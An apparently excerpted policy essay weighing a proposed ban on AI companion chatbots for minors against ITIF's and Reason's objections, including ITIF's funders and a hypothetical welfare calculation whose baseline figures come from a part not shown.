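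The letter asks for limits for minors on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not a ban. Its other demands include switching off long-term memory by default, handing users in crisis to a human, and independent testing before launch. The signatories therefore want a ban for one product and something like a context-sensitive policy for another. Since most support-seeking happens on general-purpose chatbots, isolated teenagers would lose less under this proposal than the word "ban" suggests.

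The letter's weakest point is that it omits teenagers who have few relationships to displace. A chatbot may still stop a lonely 14-year-old from looking for friends, but that is a different claim, and the letter contains no evidence for it. Not all doctors want a ban, either. The American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to members of Congress in April 2026 asking for stronger safeguards and stressing both the promise and the risks of chatbots in mental health care.

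ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* argues mainly that a ban would deprive young people of round-the-clock support, force age checks on adults, and catch products such as ChatGPT and Siri through loose definitions. The think tank prefers parental controls and more openness about the kinds of conversation a chatbot might have.

The objection about definitions is the strongest of these. It also strengthens the objection about support, which matters far more if a ban covers ChatGPT. On its own, the objection about support is weaker, because it concerns what "safe AI companions" can provide, and companions did badly in tests with simulated crises.

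ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list doesn't include OpenAI or Character.AI, and it doesn't give exact amounts. The funding gives ITIF a financial interest, which is a reason to discount forecasts that nobody can check yet, such as how much support a ban would take away. It doesn't make ITIF's arguments wrong, and anyone can check whether a bill's definition covers Siri.

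Other critics have relied on evidence that doesn't support their claims about children. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called chatbots a mental health lifeline for children, but the main study it cited was of women with anxiety disorders living near the fighting in Ukraine. Anxiety scores fell by 30% among those who used a support chatbot daily and by 45% among those who had three hours of psychotherapy a week. The chatbot result is encouraging for adults with no therapist, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a 13-year-old using Character.AI.

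The underlying disagreement between the two camps is about the great majority of teenagers, who are neither isolated nor in crisis. If the clinicians are right, companions do a little damage to almost everyone who uses them, through habits that no filter would flag. Suppose each of the 1,000 users lost half a point this way and the uneven policy prevented none of it. Its total would fall from +214.5 to −285.5, both groups would be worse off than under a ban, and no choice of weights would make the policy better than a ban. If chatbots instead gave each user an extra half point of fun or practice that the policy didn't block, isolated users would still be slightly below zero, but the total would rise to +714.5.

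An effect that small is hard to detect in any one teenager. The closest evidence is the two-week trial in which adults went without AI assistants, and it did not study AI companions.
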